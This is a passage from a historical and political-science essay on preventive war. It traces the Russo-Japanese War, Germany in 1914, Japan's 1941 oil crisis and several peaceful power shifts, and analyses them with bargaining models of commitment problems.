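Kuropatkin thought two or three more years of steady work on the railway, the fleet and the fortresses would have left Japan with little chance of winning. Japanese leaders reached much the same conclusion. Russia was also building several battleships in the Baltic, while Japan could expect no new ones before 1906. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904* adds that Japan assumed the Baltic fleet could not reach the Pacific before October 1904. An attack in February would therefore give Japan at least eight months to fight only the Russian ships already there.

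Japan and Russia had been negotiating since the summer of 1903. In *The Russo-Japanese War*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) count the failure of these talks against rational bargaining theory, because an obvious exchange was available. Japan could have accepted Russia's position in Manchuria in return for Russia leaving Korea to Japan. Russia instead asked for a neutral zone in northern Korea and a promise that Japan would not use any Korean territory for strategic purposes. Russia took weeks to answer each Japanese note, and its last reply, which conceded more, reached Tokyo only after Japan had broken off relations.

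Streich and Levy (2016), in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, accept Fearon's point that Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan, but they put more weight on the commitment problem. A better informed tsar might have offered Japan Korea at once, but Japan would have had only a promise, which Russia could have broken more easily each year as the railway improved. Russia had recently failed to complete its promised withdrawal from Manchuria, so Japan had reason to doubt such a promise.

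Russia could hardly have given Japan a firmer assurance. A limit on Russian troops in Manchuria would have meant less as the railway became able to bring more in quickly, and no Russian government would have left a gap in its main line across Asia to reassure Japan.

The expected shift was probably large enough for the models to predict war. Japan's chief of staff thought an immediate attack had an even chance of success. Suppose that chance would have fallen to one in five over three years. Under Powell's condition, extended over several years as in the earlier worked example, war is then certain if fighting would destroy less than about 16% of what was at stake. Japanese officials seem to have expected a fairly cheap war. They planned to spend about 450 million yen, but the war cost Japan around 1.7 billion yen, six to seven times the government's yearly revenue before the war, and more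 than 80,000 Japanese died.

At first the war went as Japan had hoped. The first corps from European Russia began arriving at the front only in mid-June, after Japan had landed three armies and won three battles. Between May and October the Russian army in Manchuria lost 100,000 men to wounds, death and sickness, and received only 21,000 replacements. Kuropatkin believed one more troop train a day would have let him win the battle of Liaoyang at the end of that summer.

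But the attack also made Russia improve the railway much faster. Russia tripled the number of trains in ten months and built the Baikal line under emergency orders. Cloman reported that the Japanese admitted they had miscalculated about the railway, and he inferred that they had not expected Russia to close the gap during the war. A preventive war can speed up the change it is meant to prevent, so the attacker has to win before the other side catches up.

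Japan only just managed this. It destroyed the Baltic fleet at Tsushima in May 1905, but it was running out of money and officers, and the Russian army was still growing. Russia made peace that September largely because a revolution had broken out at home. Japan gained control of Korea, Port Arthur and the railway in southern Manchuria.

### What German leaders said about Russia

Russia had kept many of its best troops on its western frontier during the war with Japan, because it feared Germany and Austria-Hungary. Even so, in 1914 it had just 13 railway lines leading to that frontier, and only eight could carry trains in both directions at once. Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 lines. 1914-1918-online's *Railways Russian Empire* estimates that Russia needed a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its troops, at least twice as long as Germany and Austria-Hungary.

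Germany's war plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on this delay. Most of the army would go west to defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force held the east until trains brought the rest back. German troops could be in position in just over two weeks. By 1914 Germany had sixteen double-track lines to the west, compared with nine routes in 1870.

Russia was trying to shorten the delay. In the winter of 1913–1914, France agreed to let it borrow up to 500 million francs a year in Paris for five years to build railways. In return, Russia had to build lines with military uses and enlarge its army. Under the "Great Programme", the Russian army would grow by almost 40 percent by 1917. German planners thought Russia would by then be able to concentrate its army in about 18 days, only a few days more than Germany needed.

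If Russia was ready after 30 days, the small German force in the east would have to hold out for about 12 days until the six weeks were over. If Russia needed only 18 days, the force would have to hold out for about 24. A few extra railway lines could therefore ruin the German plan, much as a few improvements to steamships had opened China's rivers.

At a meeting with the Kaiser on 8 December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and said that the sooner it came, the better. On 12 May 1914 he told his Austrian counterpart, Conrad von Hötzendorf, that any delay would reduce their chances. A few weeks later he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to arrange an early war. By Jagow's account, written after the war, Moltke said that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany could still cope with its enemies.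 Jagow answered that he did not want a preventive war.

Jagow himself wrote in similar terms during the July crisis. On 18 July he told the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany with the number of its soldiers. He added that Germany's own alliance was getting weaker. He repeated that he did not want a preventive war, but said Germany must not run away if a fight came.

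The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was gloomier. He wondered whether to plant new trees on his estate near the Oder, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway. On 7 July his assistant, Kurt Riezler, recorded him saying that the future belonged to Russia, which was growing and becoming a heavier nightmare for Germany. Historians have doubted this evidence because Riezler seems to have rewritten parts of his diary for that month. But in 1918 Bethmann told the politician Conrad Haussmann that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive. He said the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without losing, but not in two years' time.

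### Was 1914 a preventive war?

These fears might have stayed private if a Bosnian Serb had not killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne at Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. A week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if that brought war with Russia. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia on 28 July, Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

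The historian Fritz Fischer blamed the war mainly on Germany's leaders in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969). He saw the meeting of December 1912 as evidence that they had decided on war well in advance, and thought they wanted to dominate Europe as well as forestall Russia. In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland (2000) accepts much of Fischer's evidence but explains it by German leaders' fear of decline. In Copeland's account, they knew their army was at its strongest relative to Russia's, and they used the crisis to start a major war while making Russia look like the aggressor.

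Much of what Bethmann did fits either a plan for war or a gamble that Russia would back down. On 30 July he pressed Vienna to halt its troops in Belgrade and negotiate. This could have been a late attempt to avoid a European war or, as Copeland thinks, a way to place the blame on Russia. The 1912 meeting is also weak evidence for a plan, because the government did little afterwards to prepare the economy for war.

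Germany's total output had grown by around 3% a year since the 1880s, about as fast as Russia's. In 1913 Germany made about 17 million tons of steel, and Russia made less than 5 million. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes said in 1911 that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe.

The military decline that Moltke feared was also partly Germany's own choice. France trained about four-fifths of its young men as soldiers, while Germany trained little more than half. Moltke's staff asked for three more army corps in late 1912, but the war minister refused, partly because he worried that a larger army would bring in more middle-class officers and socialist recruits. A government that expects to lose an arms race does not have to start a war if it can still raise more soldiers.

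*Armaments and the Coming of War* (Stevenson, 1996) traces how the powers had increased their military readiness in each crisis since 1905. This arms race made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but a political crisis was still needed to start one. Germany had not attacked in 1905, when it would have met much less resistance because Russia was losing in Manchuria and had a revolution at home. The following year, Germany gave way to France in a dispute over Morocco.

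Events in the Balkans help explain why 1914 was different. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the wars of 1912–1913, and German leaders feared that Austria-Hungary, their only reliable ally, would collapse or change sides if it did not respond to the assassination in Sarajevo. *The Sleepwalkers* (Clark, 2012) also emphasizes French and Russian choices. France had assured Russia of its support in a war that began in the Balkans, and Russia decided to back Serbia and was the first great power to mobilise its whole army. In Clark's account, the leaders of several countries took risks whose results they did not foresee.

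The preventive motive probably explains why the German army welcomed a war with Russia and why Bethmann accepted the risk of one, but it does not explain why the crisis began in Serbia or why earlier crises had ended in peace. Without the Great Programme, Germany might still have supported Austria-Hungary, but its generals would have had a weaker case against waiting.

Russia could in principle have offered Germany a guarantee by agreeing with it on a limit to railway lines, which are easy to count and therefore to check. But Russia had 13 lines against 32 and would not have agreed to keep that disadvantage, and France was paying it to build more. Germany saw the Russian programme as a dangerous rise, but Russian leaders saw it as a recovery from the defeat of 1905 and a way to stop giving in to threats, as they had in 1909 over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia.

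Years before the war, Moltke warned the Kaiser that a modern war would be long and exhausting, and on 29 July 1914 he wrote that a European war would ruin the continent's civilisation for decades. In the simplest bargaining models, the prospect of such a ruinous war makes peace more attractive, but it loses most of its deterrent effect on someone who believes, as Moltke did, that war will come in any case.

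Suppose a country has a 60% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 40% chance in three years, and that either war would destroy half the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.30 of the prize. If the country waits, it can expect 0.20 if war comes anyway, or 0.50 if peace lasts and it keeps half the prize. Ignoring the three years in between, waiting is better unless the country thinks the later war is more than two-thirds likely. A leader who is certain of the later war will attack at once, however terrible the war, because waiting would not prevent the destruction.

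### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan had controlled Manchuria since attacking it in 1931 and had been at war with the rest of China since 1937. It produced less than a tenth of its oil and bought about four-fifths from the United States, along with much of its scrap iron and many of its machine tools.

The American government cut this trade in stages. In 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel, then banned exports of scrap iron after Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina. In July 1941 Japan began to occupy the south of the colony, which brought its bombers within range of British Malaya. President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, another major oil producer, took similar steps.

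Under the freeze, Japan could still legally buy oil with a licence, but the officials in charge would not release the dollars to pay for it. Shipments stopped, and Roosevelt did not restart them when he learned this in September. Historians still disagree about whether he intended a complete embargo from the start.

On 31 July Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months if the country went to war. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour and demanded a quick decision. Synthetic oil from coal could not fill the gap, because building the plants would have taken several years and a lot of scarce steel.

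At an imperial conference on 5 November, planners gave the following forecast for a war in which Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

| Million kilolitres of oil | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 8.40 | 4.05 | 1.65 |
| New supply, including captured oil | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Use | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Stock at the end | 4.05 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
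| Left above a minimum reserve of 1.5 | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

First-year use averages about 430,000 kilolitres a month. The forecast left Japan with about eleven days' oil above its minimum reserve at the end of the second year. Its third-year supply included 4.5 million kilolitres from captured oilfields. Japan captured the fields, but American submarines sank so many of its tankers that less than one million kilolitres reached Japan in 1944.

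The naval balance was changing just as quickly. In July 1940 Congress had approved a huge naval building programme. Japanese planners thought their fleet was a little over 70% as large as the American one in 1941, and that the ratio would fall to about half by 1943 and 30% by 1944. Loss of oil would also have made Japan's ships less useful. Japan expected a much larger and faster shift than the one Germany had feared in 1914. Its navy also wanted to make its landings before winter weather worsened conditions at sea.

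### Copeland's theory of expected trade

Liberals have long argued that trade prevents war because each side would lose profitable business. Realists reply that a country dependent on foreign oil has a reason to seize the oilfields before someone cuts off its supply. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tried to reconcile these views by arguing that leaders care more about the trade they expect in the future than about current trade. In his theory, a dependent country stays peaceful while it expects to keep buying what it needs, but its dependence becomes a reason for war if it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

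Suppose, for example, that trade is worth 10 a year to a country, that losing it would cost 20 a year because factories would close, and that a war would cost the equivalent of 5 a year. If q is the probability that trade will continue, peace is worth 10q − 20(1 − q), which is better than −5 only if q is more than one half. Even a country earning the full 10 this year would therefore do better to go to war if it thought its suppliers would probably stop selling. A country with little trade today might still keep the peace because it expected a good trade agreement.

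Japan fits this theory in several ways. In Copeland's account, its leaders began to fear for their trade when the United States raised tariffs in 1930 and the British Empire did so in 1932. The navy had been reluctant to fight the United States, but after the freeze Nagano pressed for a decision. Japan had also tried and failed to secure a long-term oil supply before the freeze. It asked the Dutch East Indies for more than 3 million tons a year, but the oil companies offered only a little over half of that.

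The main objection is that Japan's own expansion largely caused the embargo. The United States kept selling Japan oil through the first four years of the war in China, and tightened the restrictions after particular Japanese advances. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the move into southern Indochina and stated that the risk of war with Britain and the United States would not deter Japan. Japan's leaders expected less trade partly because they intended to keep expanding.

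Copeland's theory can allow for this, since a buyer's conduct may affect what its supplier does, and each side's response may make matters worse. But expansion then leads to the expectation of lost trade, which leads to war, and something else has to explain the expansion. Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by leaving China. The army minister, Tojo Hideki, told the cabinet in October 1941 that withdrawal would waste the sacrifices of the war and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. The embargo explains Japan's decision to fight the United States better than its refusal to leave China.

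In November 1941 Japan and the United States came close to a temporary deal. Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, and American officials drafted a three-month truce with limited supplies. The Americans dropped the plan on 26 November, after China and Britain objected and reports arrived of a Japanese convoy sailing south. Even with a truce, the United States could have stopped the oil again once its fleet was larger. A big advance shipment would have reassured Japan, but it would also have given Japan enough fuel to start the war later.

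This is close to the supply problem that Monteiro and Debs described. A promise to keep selling oil was credible only if Japan could credibly promise to stop expanding. Neither side could make a promise the other would believe, and by then neither trusted the other.

### Expecting a quick victory

The United States had about five times Japan's GDP, and in August 1941 young officials at a Japanese government institute predicted that Japan would lose a long war. Japan's leaders hoped to take Southeast Asia within about five months and hold it until the Americans tired of fighting or Germany won in Europe. Few of them thought they could conquer the United States. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who designed the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could win victories for six months to a year but had no confidence in a longer war.

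Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, argues that such plans for rapid victory determine whether a declining state attacks. A surprise move around or through the enemy's defences could win the war with few losses, but the opportunity disappears as the rising state gets enough troops to fill the gaps. The declining state can't win better terms by revealing the plan, because the rising state would then prepare for it. The rising state therefore offers too little.

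Lee tested this on twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 whose relative GDP had changed by at least 20% over roughly a decade. All five declining states that had a plan of this kind attacked, including Japan in 1904, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. The other seven could expect only to wear the enemy down. Two of them kept the peace, one attacked, and in the remaining four cases the rising state started the war.

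Lee also tested Copeland's earlier theory on these cases. That theory predicts that when there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it has marked military superiority. It correctly predicted four of the twelve outcomes, while Lee's own theory correctly predicted seven. Both of Japan's attacks count against Copeland's theory, because Lee judges that Japan had no such superiority in either case.

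Lee's sample is smaller than it looks, because its ten cases of war come from only six outbreaks, and four of the ten come from the First World War. In that war, Germany counts as declining relative to Russia and rising relative to Britain and France. It is hard to say which comparison mattered most to Germany's leaders, though Moltke talked mainly about Russia.

A government may also plan for a quick victory because it already wants a war. Lee replies that governments cannot produce a good plan whenever they need one, or they would never fight wars of attrition. This is a fair point, but Yamamoto began planning the Pearl Harbor raid in January 1941 because he thought war was becoming likely. His navy then spent months training pilots and adapting torpedoes to the harbour's shallow water. The raid made war with the United States look less hopeless, but it left Japan with no way to end it.

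## Rapid shifts that did not bring great-power war, 1895 to the present

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war partly because their leaders expected to be weaker later. Leaders in London around 1900, Washington in the late 1940s and Moscow in the 1980s had similar expectations, but none attacked their rising rival. A list of only wars and collapses omits such cases and makes it look as if every rapid shift ends in disaster.

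After 1945, a government with enough nuclear weapons to destroy any attacker had little reason to fear invasion, even if its economy was failing. But a weak state about to build its first bomb became a tempting target, and stronger states have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

### Britain gives way to the United States

In Bairoch's estimates, the American share of world manufacturing rose from 14.7% in 1880 to 23.6% in 1900, while Britain's fell from 22.9% to 18.5%. The United States was therefore gaining on Britain by more than 3% a year, faster than Britain had gained on China before the Opium War.

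In 1895 Britain and the United States quarrelled over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused. On 17 December President Cleveland told Congress that the United States would decide the border itself and resist any British attempt to cross it. Salisbury thought a war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility. His cabinet preferred to negotiate, and in 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land.

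Britain made larger concessions over the next few years. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say in any canal across Central America. In 1903 a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one Briton settled the border between Alaska and Canada. President Roosevelt had sent troops to Alaska and let it be known that he would enforce the border he claimed if the tribunal ruled against him. The British member voted with the Americans, which infuriated Canada.

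The harm a war would have done explains much of this. In 1895 the Royal Navy was far stronger than the American navy and could have blockaded American ports, but Britain had no hope of conquering a country of 70 million people. Canada had only about 5 million people, and Britain could not defend its border with the United States for long. The United States was also Britain's largest supplier of wheat. Britain had more to lose in such a war than it could gain from the stretch of South American jungle in dispute.

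Britain could give way more safely because the United States was far away, had a tiny army and could not threaten the British Isles. Ministers did foresee the growth of American power. In 1901 Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, wrote that the Americans could afford to build a bigger navy than Britain's if they chose to, and that he would avoid any quarrel with them. Salisbury, who understood the case for preventive war, reflected the next year that Britain had missed its one chance to reduce American power forty years earlier, during the American Civil War.

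Germany's rise explains the later concessions well, but the first one less well. The Kaiser angered Britain in January 1896 by congratulating the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid, a few days before the cabinet decided to negotiate over Venezuela. But Germany did not begin building a large battle fleet until 1898. By 1901 that fleet was growing and much of the British army was tied down in South Africa. Lynch argues in *Historical Insights Into Great Power Competition* that a shared threat from a third power does far more than a shared ideology to bring great powers together.

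Political scientists have argued over whether shared institutions also mattered. John Owen wrote in 1994 that liberals in both countries saw the other country as a fellow democracy and pressed their governments to settle. Christopher Layne found the same year that British ministers had worried about their lack of spare ships and paid little attention to American democracy. Britain's other agreements support Layne. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia, an autocracy, in 1907. Britain evidently did not need shared institutions to compromise, though a common language and similar politics probably made it easier for ministers to defend the concessions at home.

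Most of the concessions added little to American strength, and Fearon expects gradual transfers to stay peaceful under that condition. The canal was an exception because it would let the American fleet change oceans much faster. In 1898 the battleship *Oregon* had needed 66 days to sail from San Francisco to Florida around South America. Britain accepted this gain because it no longer planned to fight the United States, and by 1906 it had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada.

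### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might take up to twenty years to build its own. In July 1949 American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military, though officers often spoke of it cryptically because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it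 accepted international control of atomic energy.

The loudest calls for preventive war came after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had offered to destroy the Soviet bomb plants. President Truman then said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

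Moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union were sincere, but they were also useful because the military case for an attack was weak. The United States had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 at the end of 1948. According to Holloway, a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, in May 1949 that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities with 133 bombs would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe, whose freedom the United States most wanted to protect.

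Suppose the monopoly gave the United States an 80% chance of winning a war, and that losing the monopoly would have reduced the chance to 50%. Under Powell's condition, war between patient governments would then be certain if fighting destroyed less than about 23% of what was at stake. A war that left western Europe occupied and had to be won by invading Russia would have destroyed much more than that.

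The two sides could not agree on a settlement either. In 1946 the American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The United States would destroy its bombs only after inspections had begun, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Each feared that once it had disarmed or opened its factories, the other would keep the advantage.

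Losing the monopoly was also a smaller change than it had seemed. The American stockpile grew to about 300 bombs in 1950 and more than 1,000 by 1953, so the United States was far better placed to attack after the Soviet test than before it. Officers kept proposing preventive war until the mid-1950s. By then hydrogen bombs had made the likely damage much worse, and Eisenhower's government formally ruled out such a war in 1954.

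### The debate over China's bomb

China began its nuclear weapons programme in 1955, and by the summer of 1963 American analysts expected a test within a year or two. President Kennedy feared that the test would be the worst event of the decade. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions of attacking the programme as mere talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials did much more than talk.

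In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called open force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated, so officials looked for ways to involve Moscow. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) recounts one official's suggestion of an "accidental drop" of bombs on the Chinese nuclear plants.

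That July, Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would show more restraint once it had the bomb, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Plotting with Americans against another communist state would also have ruined his standing with other communist parties.

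In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, offered to send commandos. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach sites so far inland, and he did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The CIA and the Pentagon kept studying covert raids after Kennedy died in November.

The State Department planner Robert Johnson made the main case against attacking China's nuclear programme. He argued in October 1963 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. In April 1964 he added that an attack might miss hidden sites, provoke retaliation against Taiwan and delay the programme by only four or five years.

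Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, thought this view too short-sighted. At a planning lunch in September 1964, he pointed out that Soviet power had grown enormously in the fifteen years since the first Soviet test. He said China might have crude intercontinental missiles in another fifteen years, and that a limited air attack on two plants would gain two to five years. Johnson answered that China was much less advanced than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that the United States would find it very hard to repeat the attack each time China rebuilt. Johnson's superior, Walt Rostow, thought nuclear weapons had made Moscow more cautious. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China* records the exchange.

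They disagreed about how far ahead to look, and models of preventive war differ on the same question. China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in 1980, almost exactly as Rowen had forecast. But by then the United States was treating China as a partner against the Soviet Union. Rowen had predicted China's weapons correctly but misjudged its future relations with the United States, and the case for a preventive attack depends on getting both right.

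On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack it without provocation. Lyndon Johnson, who was running for election as the peace candidate, agreed. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

Errors in American intelligence would have made a successful attack difficult. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, made with material from a suspected reactor at Baotou, and in late August they predicted no test before the end of the year. China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought was behind schedule. Chinese workers had assembled the device on 19 August, so American bombers could have destroyed both sites in September without preventing the test.

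### The Soviet retreat, 1985 to 1991

The Soviet economy grew quickly until about 1960, then more slowly in each decade. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) found that its performance became much worse in the mid-1970s and that its growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Before 1914, Britain's economy had grown 0.8 points a year more slowly than Germany's, which was enough to alarm British politicians.

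Technology was a bigger problem than these figures suggest. According to a congressional study described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, Soviet engineers took longer to copy an IBM computer than IBM took to design it. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned that new electronics were making conventional weapons nearly as destructive as small nuclear ones. Unless the Soviet Union could make good computers, its army would fall further behind each year.

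Oil had helped the Soviet government put off reform. Oil and gas earned the country more than half of its hard currency, which it used to buy Western machinery and tens of millions of tons of grain a year. After Saudi Arabia raised its output, the average price of oil fell to about 14 dollars a barrel in 1986, half its 1985 level. Like Chile with its nitrate, the Soviet Union had relied on a single export and had to borrow when the price fell. But Soviet growth had already been slowing for 25 years, so the fall in oil prices made an existing problem urgent.

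Gorbachev began to withdraw troops from Afghanistan in 1988 and that December promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Germany reunited in October 1990 and joined the western alliance as one country. West Germany had agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards bringing Soviet troops home and housing them, and lent another 3 billion without interest. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states, leaving Russia with about half of the Soviet population.

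A gap of one percentage point a year had thus led to the loss, within about two years, of an entire alliance and half a country. Soviet forces killed protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, the breakup led to several local wars, and Russia later invaded Ukraine. But Moscow did not attack the United States or its allies to halt the decline.

### Economic pressure or Gorbachev?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because the alternatives had become too expensive. Gorbachev's critics opposed particular concessions, but most lacked a convincing policy of their own and accepted that the country was in crisis. *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English 2002) gives more credit to Gorbachev and the reformers around him, who wanted better relations with the West for their own sake.

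The two sides disagree less than they seem to. English accepts that economic decline was necessary for the reforms. In their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth say only that decline made retreat the most likely response, and they do not think anything made it certain. They also think Gorbachev would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its people had not risen against their governments.

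The historian Mark Kramer objected that Soviet leaders already knew about the economic decline in 1980, yet none of them considered anything like Gorbachev's reforms. In response, *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014) cites the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, when Solidarity, an independent trade union, was threatening communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the meeting that Soviet troops would stay out of Poland even if Solidarity took power, partly because western sanctions would be costly.

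The Polish government declared martial law three days later, so Andropov's statement was never tested. Soviet leaders had been pressing the Poles for months to crush Solidarity themselves. But in 1989 Gorbachev accepted a Polish government led by Solidarity. Economic weakness can explain why Moscow would not invade in either year, but it does not explain why Gorbachev stopped asking local communists to use force. That seems to have been his own choice, and another leader could have made the retreat slower and much bloodier.

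Gorbachev had no promising war available, so neither explanation depends on him being peaceful enough to resist one. An attack on the United States or its allies would probably have destroyed the Soviet Union, a loss far too large to meet Powell's condition. Soviet nuclear weapons also made the shift less frightening, since no one could invade a country with tens of thousands of warheads, however outdated its factories were. Brooks and Wohlforth call this a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier to accept. They add that the weapons changed little in those years, so deterrence cannot explain why the retreat began when it did.

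*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) cites the Soviet collapse as evidence that the balance between great powers can change without a war. It predicts that mutual deterrence will restrain the United States and China in the same way, unless only one of them acquires a reliable way to disarm the other, which the paper considers unlikely.

### Attacks on weaker states' nuclear programmes

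Stronger states have been much more willing to attack countries that could not hit back as hard. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, and describes many others that governments considered but did not carry out. The table groups the main cases by target and adds the attacks of 2025.

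| Programme | Who attacked it or considered doing so | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (plant in Norway) | Britain and its allies, 1942–1944 | Attacked |
| Iraq | Iran 1980, Israel 1981, the United States and Britain in the 1990s | Attacked |
| Iran | Iraq from 1984, Israel and the United States 2025 | Attacked |
| Syria | Israel 2007 | Attacked |
| Israel | Egypt 1967, Iraq 1991 | Egypt held back, Iraqi missiles missed |
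| Soviet Union | Some American officials, 1950s | No attack |
| China | The United States 1963–1964, the Soviet Union 1969 | No attack |
| South Africa | The Soviet Union, 1970s | No attack, after Washington declined to help |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–1987 | No attack, one raid cancelled at the last minute |
| India | Pakistan 1984 | No attack |
| North Korea | The United States 1994 | No attack, temporary agreement |

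Most of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They seem to have treated the American raids on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of the Gulf War. Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in each of its raids. The 1981 raid, on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, killed eleven people and did not start a wider war.

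Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed attacks and serious plans between 1941 and 2000. They found that fear of retaliation or foreign criticism did not deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. But the records on China and North Korea show officials worrying a great deal about retaliation. With so few attacks, the statistics may not detect an effect that mattered in particular cases.

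In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought openly and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. The two countries exchanged direct missile and air attacks in 2024. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and American aircraft also struck three nuclear sites. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) treats these strikes as part of a policy that began with Osiraq. The attack went against the 2012 forecast but fits the theory behind it, since the two countries had by then fought openly.

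Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but could not stop the bombing. The bombing was still more expensive than the earlier raids, and its results were less clear. Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the attack, and afterwards international inspectors could no longer confirm where it was. The Belfer Center warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. After 1981, for example, Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium on a much larger scale. The United States invaded in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had, and Debs and Monteiro have modelled that war as preventive.

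Some writers now propose sabotaging rival AI projects. Sabotage carries less risk of war, but its effects may not last. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, and Iran soon replaced them.

These attacks fit the commitment problem better than the great-power cases do. A first bomb would change a weak state's bargaining position almost overnight, and an attacker risks very little by bombing one reactor. The danger of attack should therefore be greatest just before a country gets a usable weapon and fall once it can retaliate.

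### How much was luck?

Lee's theory of rapid victory, which accounted for the wars of 1904, 1914 and 1941, also fits most of the peaceful cases. Britain had no quick way to defeat the United States. American planners did not believe that atomic bombing would defeat the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders could not disarm the United States. Each declining power could also stay reasonably safe without fighting, behind an ocean or a nuclear arsenal, whereas Austria-Hungary's leaders in 1914 thought their state might not survive another retreat.

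China in 1964 is the exception. The United States could have bombed this much weaker opponent with tolerable military losses, so peace depended more on judgement than in the other cases. Kennedy might have acted if he had lived, or if Khrushchev had agreed.

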